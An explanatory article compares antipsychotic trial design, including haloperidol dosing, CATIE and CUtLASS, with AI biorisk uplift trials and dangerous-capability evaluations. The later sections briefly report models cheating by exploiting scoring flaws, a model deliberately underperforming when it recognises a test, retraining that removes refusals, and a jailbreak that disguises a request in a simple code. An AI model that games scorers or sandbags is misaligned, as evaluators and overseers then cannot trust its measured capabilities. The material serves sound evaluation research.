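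But the trials rarely admitted the severely ill patients for whom the guidance allowed high doses, partly because participants had to be able to give informed consent. Some protocols also prevented doctors from prescribing lower doses. Three olanzapine trials allowed 10 to 20 mg of haloperidol, so even the minimum was above the US limit for moderate illness, and two early risperidone trials fixed the haloperidol dose at 20 mg. By the test applied to celecoxib, that both drugs' doses should be at similar points in their approved ranges, most of these trials look unfair to haloperidol.

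### Geddes and the 12 mg threshold

*Atypical antipsychotics in the treatment of schizophrenia* (Geddes, Freemantle and colleagues, 2000) tested whether the dose of the older drug had changed the results in 52 pooled randomised trials with 12,649 patients. The trials compared six newer drugs with older ones (usually haloperidol or chlorpromazine) or with each other. The results varied widely, even between trials of the same two drugs. In a meta-regression, which checks whether some feature of the trials predicts their results, the dose of the older drug explained the variation.

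In trials where the older drug's dose was equivalent to 12 mg of haloperidol a day or less, the newer drugs had no advantage in symptom relief or in dropout rate, which the researchers used as a measure of overall tolerability. The newer drugs still caused fewer movement effects. Geddes and colleagues recommended starting with an older drug unless the patient had already failed on one or had unacceptable movement effects.

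Investigators randomized which drug each patient received, but not which dose each trial used. The high-dose trials were generally older and tested a different mix of drugs, so factors other than dose could explain part of the pattern. The trials were also short, with a median follow-up of 6.5 weeks, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills.

Doctors who wrote to the BMJ objected that dropout is a weak measure of tolerability, since a patient who leaves because the drug isn't working counts the same as one who leaves because of side effects. Taylor (2001), in *Pragmatic considerations are important when considering which drug to prescribe*, added that patients tolerate the older drugs badly even at low doses. In a later set of 93 trials, people on older drugs had about 1.5 times the odds of dropping out, so overall tolerability is less settled than the 2000 analysis suggested.

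Taylor's point about low doses fits the evidence on receptors. In the binding model, 12 mg of haloperidol occupies about 90% of D2 receptors, well above the level at which movement effects become common, so it is not really a low dose. Of the 49 trials with a reported dose in the Hugenholtz review, 28 averaged 12 mg or less, but only seven averaged 7.5 mg or less. The trials below the Geddes threshold probably still gave many patients more haloperidol than they needed, which may be one reason the difference in movement effects remained.

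### What later meta-analyses found

Nine years later, Leucht, Corves and colleagues (2009), in *Second-generation versus first-generation antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia*, pooled 150 double-blind trials of nine newer drugs. By contrast, they found that the comparator's dose had no consistent effect on the results, and neither did the trial's sponsor. Four of the newer drugs (amisulpride, clozapine, olanzapine and risperidone) relieved symptoms somewhat better than the older drugs, and the other five did not. All nine caused fewer movement side effects than haloperidol, even when the haloperidol dose was low.

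This seriously challenges the idea that the haloperidol dose created the whole advantage, but it is less of a challenge to the idea that the dose enlarged it. If occupancy is already about 90% at 10 mg, going to 20 mg adds only about five points, so a regression across trials that mostly used 8 to 20 mg would be unlikely to show a large effect. A comparison with 3 or 4 mg would be more informative, but very few trials used doses that low.

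In later pooled data, people who took less than 12 mg of haloperidol a day had significantly fewer movement effects than those who took more, and the same was true with a cutoff of 7.5 mg. The lower doses relieved symptoms about as well. But even at the lower doses, haloperidol caused more movement effects than any other antipsychotic in the comparison.

Haloperidol is therefore an unusually harsh comparator at any dose. In their 2013 update, Cochrane reviewers concluded that trials of new antipsychotics should use it less often as the comparison drug, according to National Elf Service's *Cochrane review finds that haloperidol is an effective antipsychotic*.

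### CATIE and CUtLASS

The US National Institute of Mental Health paid for CATIE, a trial that used a milder older drug. Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues (2005) report in *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia* that 1,493 people at 57 American sites received perphenazine or one of four newer drugs for up to 18 months, without patients or doctors knowing which. The investigators chose perphenazine instead of haloperidol because it is less potent and has moderate side effects, and set its dose at 8 to 32 mg a day to avoid the movement effects that "may have biased previous comparisons". Drug companies donated the drugs and advised on doses of their own products, but had no other part in the design or analysis.

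| | Perphenazine | Olanzapine | Quetiapine | Risperidone | Ziprasidone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for any reason | 75% | 64% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Stopped because of side effects | 15% | 18% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Stopped because of movement effects | 8% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Stopped because of weight gain or metabolic effects | 1% | 9% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Stiffness, slowness or tremor on a rating scale | 6% | 8% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
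| Restlessness on a rating scale | 7% | 5% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| Gained more than 7% of body weight | 12% | 30% | 16% | 14% | 7% |

Perphenazine worked about as well as quetiapine, risperidone and ziprasidone, so its dose was not too low to help. People stayed on olanzapine longest, but its advantage over perphenazine was not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons.

The rating scales showed no significant difference in movement effects between any of the drugs. But 22 of 261 people stopped taking perphenazine because of movement effects, compared with 36 of the 1,199 people on the newer drugs. That is a relative risk of about 2.8 and a risk difference of about 5 percentage points, or about one extra patient in 18. The two findings may be compatible, because staff scored movement at set visits months apart, and doctors could prescribe other drugs in the meantime to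 relieve stiffness and tremor.

CATIE also had filters. The investigators did not assign perphenazine to any of the 231 participants (about one in six) who already had tardive dyskinesia. This protected them, but it left people known to be prone to movement effects out of the perphenazine rates. Fewer people stopped the newer drugs because of movement effects, even though those groups included such people, so the true gap may be somewhat larger than 5 percentage points. More than 40% of participants were already taking olanzapine or risperidone alone when they joined, and they stayed on their assigned treatment longer than most others.

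In this trial, the high dose of a newer drug, olanzapine, may have made the comparison unfair. Patients on olanzapine took an average of 20.1 mg a day, while American doctors at the time prescribed an average of 14 mg. Risperidone doses were almost the same inside and outside the trial (3.9 and 3.8 mg). The high dose of olanzapine may have helped it control symptoms, and may also have added to its metabolic harm.

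CUtLASS, a smaller British trial that also had public funding, recruited 227 people whose doctors wanted to change their antipsychotic because it was not working well enough or was causing side effects. The trial randomly assigned each person to an older or a newer type of drug, and the doctor then chose the specific drug. After a year, the people on newer drugs had no better quality of life, and there was no clear difference in movement effects. Doctors in the older-drug group most often chose sulpiride, which tends to disturb movement less than haloperidol does, so the result bears as much on which older drug to use as on how much of it to give.

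High haloperidol doses probably accounted for most of the newer drugs' apparent advantage in overall tolerability and some of their advantage in movement effects. I would not put a percentage on how much of the movement advantage came from dose, because so few trials tested haloperidol at 5 mg or less. At the doses studied, the newer drugs still cause fewer movement effects. The difference is large against haloperidol and looks much smaller against perphenazine or sulpiride.

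### Weight gain, blood sugar and the choice of older drug

While doctors debated movement side effects, the newer drugs were causing other harms. In CATIE, people on olanzapine gained an average of 2 lb (0.9 kg) per month of treatment, while people on perphenazine lost a little weight. Average blood sugar and blood fats also rose more on olanzapine than on any other drug in the trial. Risperidone raised prolactin, a hormone that can disrupt periods and cause breast milk to flow. The trial's results imply that for every 17 people given olanzapine instead of perphenazine, one fewer would stop treatment because of movement effects, and for every 12, one more would stop because of weight gain or metabolic effects.

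Comparing the newer drugs with haloperidol did not hide their weight gain, because haloperidol causes little. Leucht and colleagues found that most of the newer drugs caused more weight gain than haloperidol. The short length of the trials was a bigger obstacle to detecting harm. At 2 lb a month, a patient would gain only about 3 lb in a 6.5-week trial, and diabetes or heart disease would take years to develop.

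A different comparator can hide the weight gain. NIMH's *Not all antipsychotics created equal* reports that the newer drugs did not differ significantly in weight gain from the low-potency older drugs, a group that includes chlorpromazine. The low-potency drugs also tend to cause fewer movement effects than haloperidol. A trial against haloperidol would therefore show far fewer movement effects but more weight gain with olanzapine, while a trial against chlorpromazine could show little difference in either.

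## A randomised trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

Olanzapine looked better or worse depending on which older drug researchers compared it with. Researchers who test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon also have to choose what to compare the model with. They let some people use the model, give others only the internet, and count how many in each group complete a task. They call the gap between the groups uplift. They can state it as a difference or a ratio of two rates, as in a drug trial, but the event they count is a participant's success.

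These tests mostly concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who fears that such models will give malicious people skills they now lack. Anthropic is concerned with help towards serious harm that people could not have got elsewhere. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help untrained people develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to stop AI from helping anyone build such a weapon.

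If a test understates uplift, a company may release a model with weaker safeguards than the model needs. This would endanger third parties, whereas a patient at least decides to take a drug.

### How the trial worked

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. From late June to late August 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using LLMs.

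The five tasks simulated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three tasks in the core sequence. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Task | Internet only (76) | Internet and AI models (77) | Ratio |
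|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Five people in the internet group completed the core sequence, compared with four in the AI group. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. But when Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group did better at 21 of them.

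After seeing how few people had succeeded, they added a Bayesian analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 86% chance that AI helps at all. Modest help is therefore the best guess, but the data are also compatible with no help and with a doubling of the success rate.

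The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, paid for part of the trial and had one representative on its advisory board. Funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main outcome in advance, which left little room for a sponsor to influence the result.

### Nine successes

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Their pilot work had suggested that 58.5% of the internet group would complete the DNA task, but only 18% did.

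With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). RALES had the same weakness, with only 24 cases of serious hyperkalaemia.

The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect of AI help and weak evidence against a moderate one. Suppose a person thought beforehand that AI help was equally likely to double the odds of success or to have no effect. Four of the nine successes were in the AI group and five in the other, a split about 2.4 times as likely if AI help had no effect as if it doubled the odds. By a rough calculation, the person should therefore lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 30%. If the choice were instead between a tripling and no effect, the chance of a tripling would fall from 50%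 to about 14%.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the data overturned the assumption that the models did not help. This is the usual way to test whether something works, but it suits a safety question less well than a non-inferiority test like the one in PRECISION. If they had set the limit at a doubling in the success rate, their trial would have failed a non-inferiority test, because the interval for the core sequence ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling.

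### Who took part

Participants had to have no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. The 127 who took a reasoning test at the end scored about 115 on average, compared with 100 for the general population, so they were probably more capable than a random group of adults.

The participants were broadly the right people for studying the threat the researchers had in mind, which was a person with no training. How the result would change for trained people is unknown. They can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions, which should help them get more out of a model, but they also have less to learn from it. In the cell-growing task, participants' previous biology experience made no clear difference to the effect of AI, but none of them had much experience.

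The gain from AI help also depends on the success rate without it. If AI help multiplied everyone's success rate by 1.4, a group with a 6.6% chance of success would gain 2.6 percentage points, while a group with a 40% chance would gain 16. This trial left out the people who could probably do the most harm with a model, much as RALES left out the people whom spironolactone was most likely to harm.

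In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors explains that studies of experts are much harder to run. Expert teams are hard to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight because others could misuse it.

### The age of the models

The AI group started with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. When the paper came out in February 2026, most of these models were at least eight months old. METR notes in its post that four new leading models came out during the trial, and that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

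Because of this choice, the result is probably lower than it would be with current models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues saw this most clearly in the DNA task, the only one in which the AI group did worse. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

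Better advice may not improve success in the laboratory to the same degree. Even so, judging a 2026 model by a 2025 trial is like judging a drug by a trial that used a lower dose than doctors now prescribe.

### Safeguards, training and time

The researchers used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. This is like running RALES without the frequent blood tests. If removing the filters changed the recorded uplift, it raised it above what an ordinary user of the public versions would get. The effect was probably small, because the tasks were harmless and a filter might have let many of the questions through. Using models without filters is the right choice for estimating what someone who had got past the filters could do.

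All participants took a four-hour course on using LLMs before randomisation. A hostile person with months to practise, or money for better tools and more computing, might get much more out of the same models. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might help a model work out what has gone wrong with an experiment. These people may have diluted the measured effect, as people who skip their tablets do in a drug trial.

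However, the evidence that more use would have helped is weak. Heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of successfully growing cells, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models well may take more skill than four hours of training can teach. More training would probably have raised the recorded uplift, though by an unknown amount.

Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as failures in the main analysis. Among the 128 who stayed, 80% of the AI group grew cells successfully, against 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. A determined person probably resembles those who stayed. But this was the only task where restricting the analysis to them changed the result, and the researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks.

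Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) and was not allowed to study the tasks at home. A longer trial would surely have produced more successes in both groups, but it could have widened or narrowed the gap between them. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. If the models mainly save time, the internet group would catch up in a longer trial. If the models mainly help people get past obstacles, the AI group's lead in the smaller steps might turn into more completed sequences. In an antipsychotic trial, by contrast, a longer duration could only increase the number of diabetes cases recorded.

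### What the comparison group could use

The internet group could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. The researchers blocked its access to AI tools, including the AI summaries that search engines now show. Both groups could read discussion forums but could not post on them or ask anyone for advice by email or messaging.

Uplift over the internet is the right measure of how much a model adds to what people can already find. It is smaller than the model's total contribution would be for someone with no other resources. VIGOR had the same limit, because it compared rofecoxib only with naproxen. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so the internet was also a strong baseline.

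The ban on asking other people, by contrast, probably raises the recorded uplift. Someone who can ask an experienced friend needs a chatbot less, so a comparison group with such friends would presumably do better and the uplift would shrink. The ban is realistic for a lone attacker who has to work in secret.

Participants also knew which group they were in, because a chatbot can't be disguised. Those without the models may have tried harder or become discouraged. Over the eight weeks, the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that the models had helped. How knowing their group affected the results is unknown, as it was when patients in opioid trials guessed which tablets they were taking.

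### What the trial counted

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants did not have to obtain equipment or set up a workspace. They also simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the steps into a complete project. An AI model might help a great deal with the missing stages or hardly at all, so it is unknown whether leaving them out made AI help look more or less useful in the trial. The researchers state that their results do not show whether participants could set up a working laboratory or carry out a whole project without more help.

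The trial's main outcome counted participants who failed one of the three core tasks as failing all three. Like the count of serious events in the LIPID statin trial, it left out lesser effects. The count of smaller steps captured some of these, but partial progress may matter little to someone who never finishes.

Results for individual tasks are harder to interpret than the overall result. Participants chose what to work on, some tasks opened later than others, and participants had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce the virus. A difference in a later task could therefore come from who reached it and when, as well as from the models' advice.

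### Tests with other people and other tasks

Two smaller laboratory studies are no more conclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which complete beginners attempted a common laboratory procedure using either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT o1. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that this pilot had ten participants and a trend in favour of AI. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) The same paper also lists a laboratory test by Anthropic with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift.

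It also lists a controlled trial that reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. Participants in the Massachusetts trial could use both models, so newer AI does not explain the gap between 2.53 and that trial's estimate of 1.4. The gap may reflect a different task, different people or chance. The comparison gives no significance test for the two ratios.

The largest reported effect comes from tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology questions and coding tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with LLMs, or about 3.4 times as high. On one set of long virology questions, novices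 with LLMs did no better than those with only the internet.

Zhang and colleagues found this uplift with the models' ordinary safeguards in place, so weaker safeguards cannot explain why it was larger than in the laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, and that the effect may also depend on how much the user already knows.

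Novices' skill in using a model can also limit how much it helps them. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with LLMs scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times. The novices used different models from those tested alone, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that they got only part of the help a model could offer. METR similarly points out that the laboratory trial measured the models' abilities together with the participants' skill in using them.

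Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about a newer model and a different group of people. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, it judged that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic treated the model as capable of helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to make new ones, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

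That judgement is compatible with the null result in novices, because the people, the model and the available resources all differ. Anthropic drew the same distinction between users for Claude Sonnet 5, a model less capable at cyber tasks. It considered the uplift limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and was uncertain how much the model might speed up experts' work.

### How far the result should reassure

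Hong and colleagues write that their trial may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk" or of what people could do with specialised tools built on top of the models. METR also warns in its post that such trials may understate what a model can do in the real world, but maintains that the risk from AI in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, question how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against misuse, arguing that the simplest route needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But only 6.6% of that group completed the core sequence in eight weeks.

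The result changed expert opinion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. Before the results, the median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%.

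Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median rose to 0.7%.

They did not expect such a jump soon. Their median forecast for the AI group in a repeat of the trial was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low if wrong advice was a main reason participants failed, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice.

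## AI capability tests run without human participants: effort, budget and safeguards

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured the novices' skill as well as the models' abilities. Companies and governments also test models for dangerous capabilities without human participants. They give the model a task, let it work alone and count how often it succeeds. This is much faster than an eight-week trial, but the testers have to decide how much effort to put into prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget on behalf of an imagined attacker. This effort is called elicitation.

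### From a task to a score

Many tests of hacking ability use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a short piece of text, the flag, that testers have hidden inside a deliberately vulnerable program or computer. The model types a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it finishes or runs out of budget. Software called a harness or scaffold passes the commands and results back and forth. It may also condense the record of earlier steps when it grows too long for the model to read.

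Before the test, the testers choose the tools, the number of attempts, the budget and the scoring method. They usually set the budget in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A program can check a flag, but a written answer about biology needs a judge, often another AI model with a marking guide.

In a red-team evaluation, testers attack a system as an adversary would. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the harm rate depends on the test as well as the model, because changing the way testers elicit the harm, the scoring rule or the sampling changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

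The choice of harness can have the same effect. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of tasks with a plain harness that testers give to every model, and 90% with one that its developer built for it. The first score is better for comparing models, while the second is a better guide to what someone could do with this model after working on the software around it. As with the celecoxib doses in PRECISION, the fair choice depends on the decision the result is meant to inform.

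Allowing more attempts can also raise the share of challenges a model solves. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But an average success rate of 5% across challenges can instead mean that the model always solves one challenge in 20 and never solves the others, in which case more attempts add nothing. Testers can only tell these cases apart by repeating each challenge.

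### A small budget is like a short follow-up

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models' hacking skills alongside Irregular, a company that also evaluates them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded the models as unable to solve those tasks.

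Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, so each adds a little over five points. On this pattern the success rate keeps rising, but each gain takes more tokens than the last, and the next five points would take another 50 million.

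A low token limit lowers scores most on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. Models used millions of tokens on tasks that would take a person an hour, and the trend implies billions for work that would take a person a week. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

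Short drug trials likewise miss harms that take a year to develop. In both cases the limit first excludes slow outcomes, which may be the most serious.

AISI also showed that a larger token budget raises a common summary measure, the 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models in AISI's hacking tests, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

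The budget also affected the apparent speed of progress. Newer models made better use of extra tokens than older ones, so among models released over the past year the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. That would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. A government that relied on the low-budget figures would underestimate both what the models can do now and how fast they are improving.

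Testers have reasons to keep the token budget low. A run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which is trivial for an attacker. But a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several repeats of each, and running 100 tasks ten times would cost about $10,000 per model. A low limit can also keep a test usable. In its time-horizon work, AISI found that without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. It accepted that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do so that it could compare models.

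Larger budgets do not raise scores on every test. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a test of health-related answers. It expects the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model that scores 30% at every budget from 5 million to 50 million tokens has probably reached its limit with that set-up. If its score is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound on what it can do. AISI's early hacking results came from samples too small to estimate success rates precisely, and they cannot fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

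### Safeguards and retraining

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also filter the models' inputs and outputs. A test with these safeguards on resembles a drug trial at a reduced dose. The result is accurate for people who will only ever get that dose, such as ordinary users of a company's chatbot, but not for an attacker who gets around the safeguards or has a copy of the model without them.

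Such a test can also confuse a model's own refusals with its provider's filtering. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics, and separated the refusals that a model wrote from the requests that the provider's system silently dropped. The share of dropped requests was as high as 78.6%. A provider's filter applies only to requests sent through that provider, so a low harm rate that depends on it is weak evidence of how safe a stolen copy would be. Jin and colleagues also found that models with strong defences did not produce less usable content when they complied.

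The problem is sharpest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Before OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with expert knowledge of AI and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests, then used OpenAI's best methods to train others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

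One biology test asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while a retrained version scored above the experts' level of about 20%. The zero therefore measured the model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge, and publishing it alone would have been like reporting a drug's harm rate from patients who had not taken it.

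The retrained model did less well elsewhere. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of practical biological knowledge and lower on the other three main biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Taking the model's most common answer from several attempts did not help, in contrast to AISI's results on hacking.

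Retraining hardly changed the hacking scores. Gains on the hardest challenges were within the margin of error, and none of the researchers' other methods added more than four percentage points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early, which the model's original training was already meant to correct.

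OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, since it wanted to release the model. However, one choice in the comparison worked against that interest, because Wallace and colleagues retrained their own model but not the rival open models. This exaggerated gpt-oss's danger relative to the others, just as a trial would exaggerate a new drug's relative harm by giving only that drug at full dose.

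They also listed reasons why a real attacker might get better performance from it. Their training data were limited and included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were simple, although earlier studies had found that more elaborate ones improve hacking performance.

### Runs that testers drop

Sometimes a model reaches the right result by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Testers must then decide what to do with the run.

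Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing twice and cheating six times. Its success rate is 20% if testers count the cheating runs as failures, 50% if they drop them, and 80% if they count them as successes. Some testers report the length of task that a model completes half the time, so this choice can change the length they report.

Dropping runs resembles the run-in of PARADIGM-HF, which removed people who could not tolerate the drug before the count of harms began. The remaining runs are genuine, but they no longer represent everything the model does when given the task. In one respect dropping runs is worse, because testers do it after seeing the results, and the FDA does not accept that kind of exclusion in drug trials.

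Dropping runs in which the model cheated can also raise or lower the estimate. It makes the model look more skilled than counting those runs as failures would. But if the task is meant to measure hacking ability, a run in which the model breaks into the scoring system is evidence of that ability, and dropping it makes the model look safer. Estimates of what the model can do honestly and of how dangerous it is may therefore need different rules for these runs, and readers need to know how many were dropped to judge either estimate.

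### What a failure to find a capability proves

When testers look for a dangerous capability and don't find it, the model may lack the capability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. To weigh these explanations, the reader needs to know how often the same procedure finds the capability in a model that has it.

Kaur expresses this with two detection rates. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure reports danger in a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. If the procedure finds nothing in n independent attempts, the odds that the model is dangerous change as follows:

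New odds = old odds × [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Testers could use any of three procedures on 200 hypothetical models, 100 of which have the capability. The detection rates in the first and third columns are Kaur's illustrations, and the second column is another invented case.

| | Sensitive procedure | Weak procedure | Procedure with many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reporting danger in a model that has the capability (q₁) | 90% | 20% | 90% |
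| Chance of reporting danger in a model that lacks it (q₀) | 10% | 10% | 85% |
| Capable models that pass, out of 100 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Other models that pass, out of 100 | 90 | 90 | 15 |
| Share of passing models that have the capability | 10% | 47% | 40% |

Before any test, the chance that a given model had the capability was 50%. If the model fails to show the capability under the sensitive procedure, that chance falls to 10%. If it fails under the weak procedure, the chance falls only to 47%. Testers would need 19 independent failures under the weak procedure to learn as much as from one failure under the sensitive procedure.

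The third procedure finds the capability just as often as the first, but it also flags most harmless models as dangerous. Even if it fails to find the capability in five independent attempts, there is still a 12% chance that the model is dangerous. A high rate of successful attacks is therefore not enough to show that a procedure is a good test.

Testers can estimate q₁ by running the same procedure on a positive control, a model they know has the capability, and counting how often the procedure succeeds. In VIGOR, the naproxen group played a similar role for ulcers, which doctors already knew naproxen caused. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

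In the OpenAI study's biology tests, retraining raised one score from zero to above expert level, so the method could clearly bring out an ability that refusals had hidden. The hacking tests had no comparable success. Every model, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. There was no human baseline, though Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve all of the networks. The zeros suggest that the models lacked important skills, but they do not show whether a better scaffold would have revealed more, because the procedure had not produced a success without hints with any model or person.

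Tests with too few attempts can also miss rare harms. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, a benchmark of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of recording none, while an attacker who can ask 5,000 times has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one. The same benchmark works well for harms that occur once in 100 requests, which it would miss less than 1% of the time. RALES also recorded too few cases to rule out a serious risk, but in that trial no adversary was repeatedly trying to cause the harm.

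Kaur's calculations assume independent attempts, and tests often break that assumption. A tester who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has made one attempt rather than 100. Many benchmarks also contain variations on a few templates, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of test items.

A positive control can make a test procedure look more reliable than it is if the model under test recognises the test and deliberately performs worse, and the control does not. Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint and its detection rates do not come from real procedures, but its arithmetic is standard. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that more than 100 scientists and officials discussed, similarly concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a model that gave bomb-making instructions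 when someone disguised the request in a simple code, a weakness discovered only after the model's release.

### Tests that overstate danger

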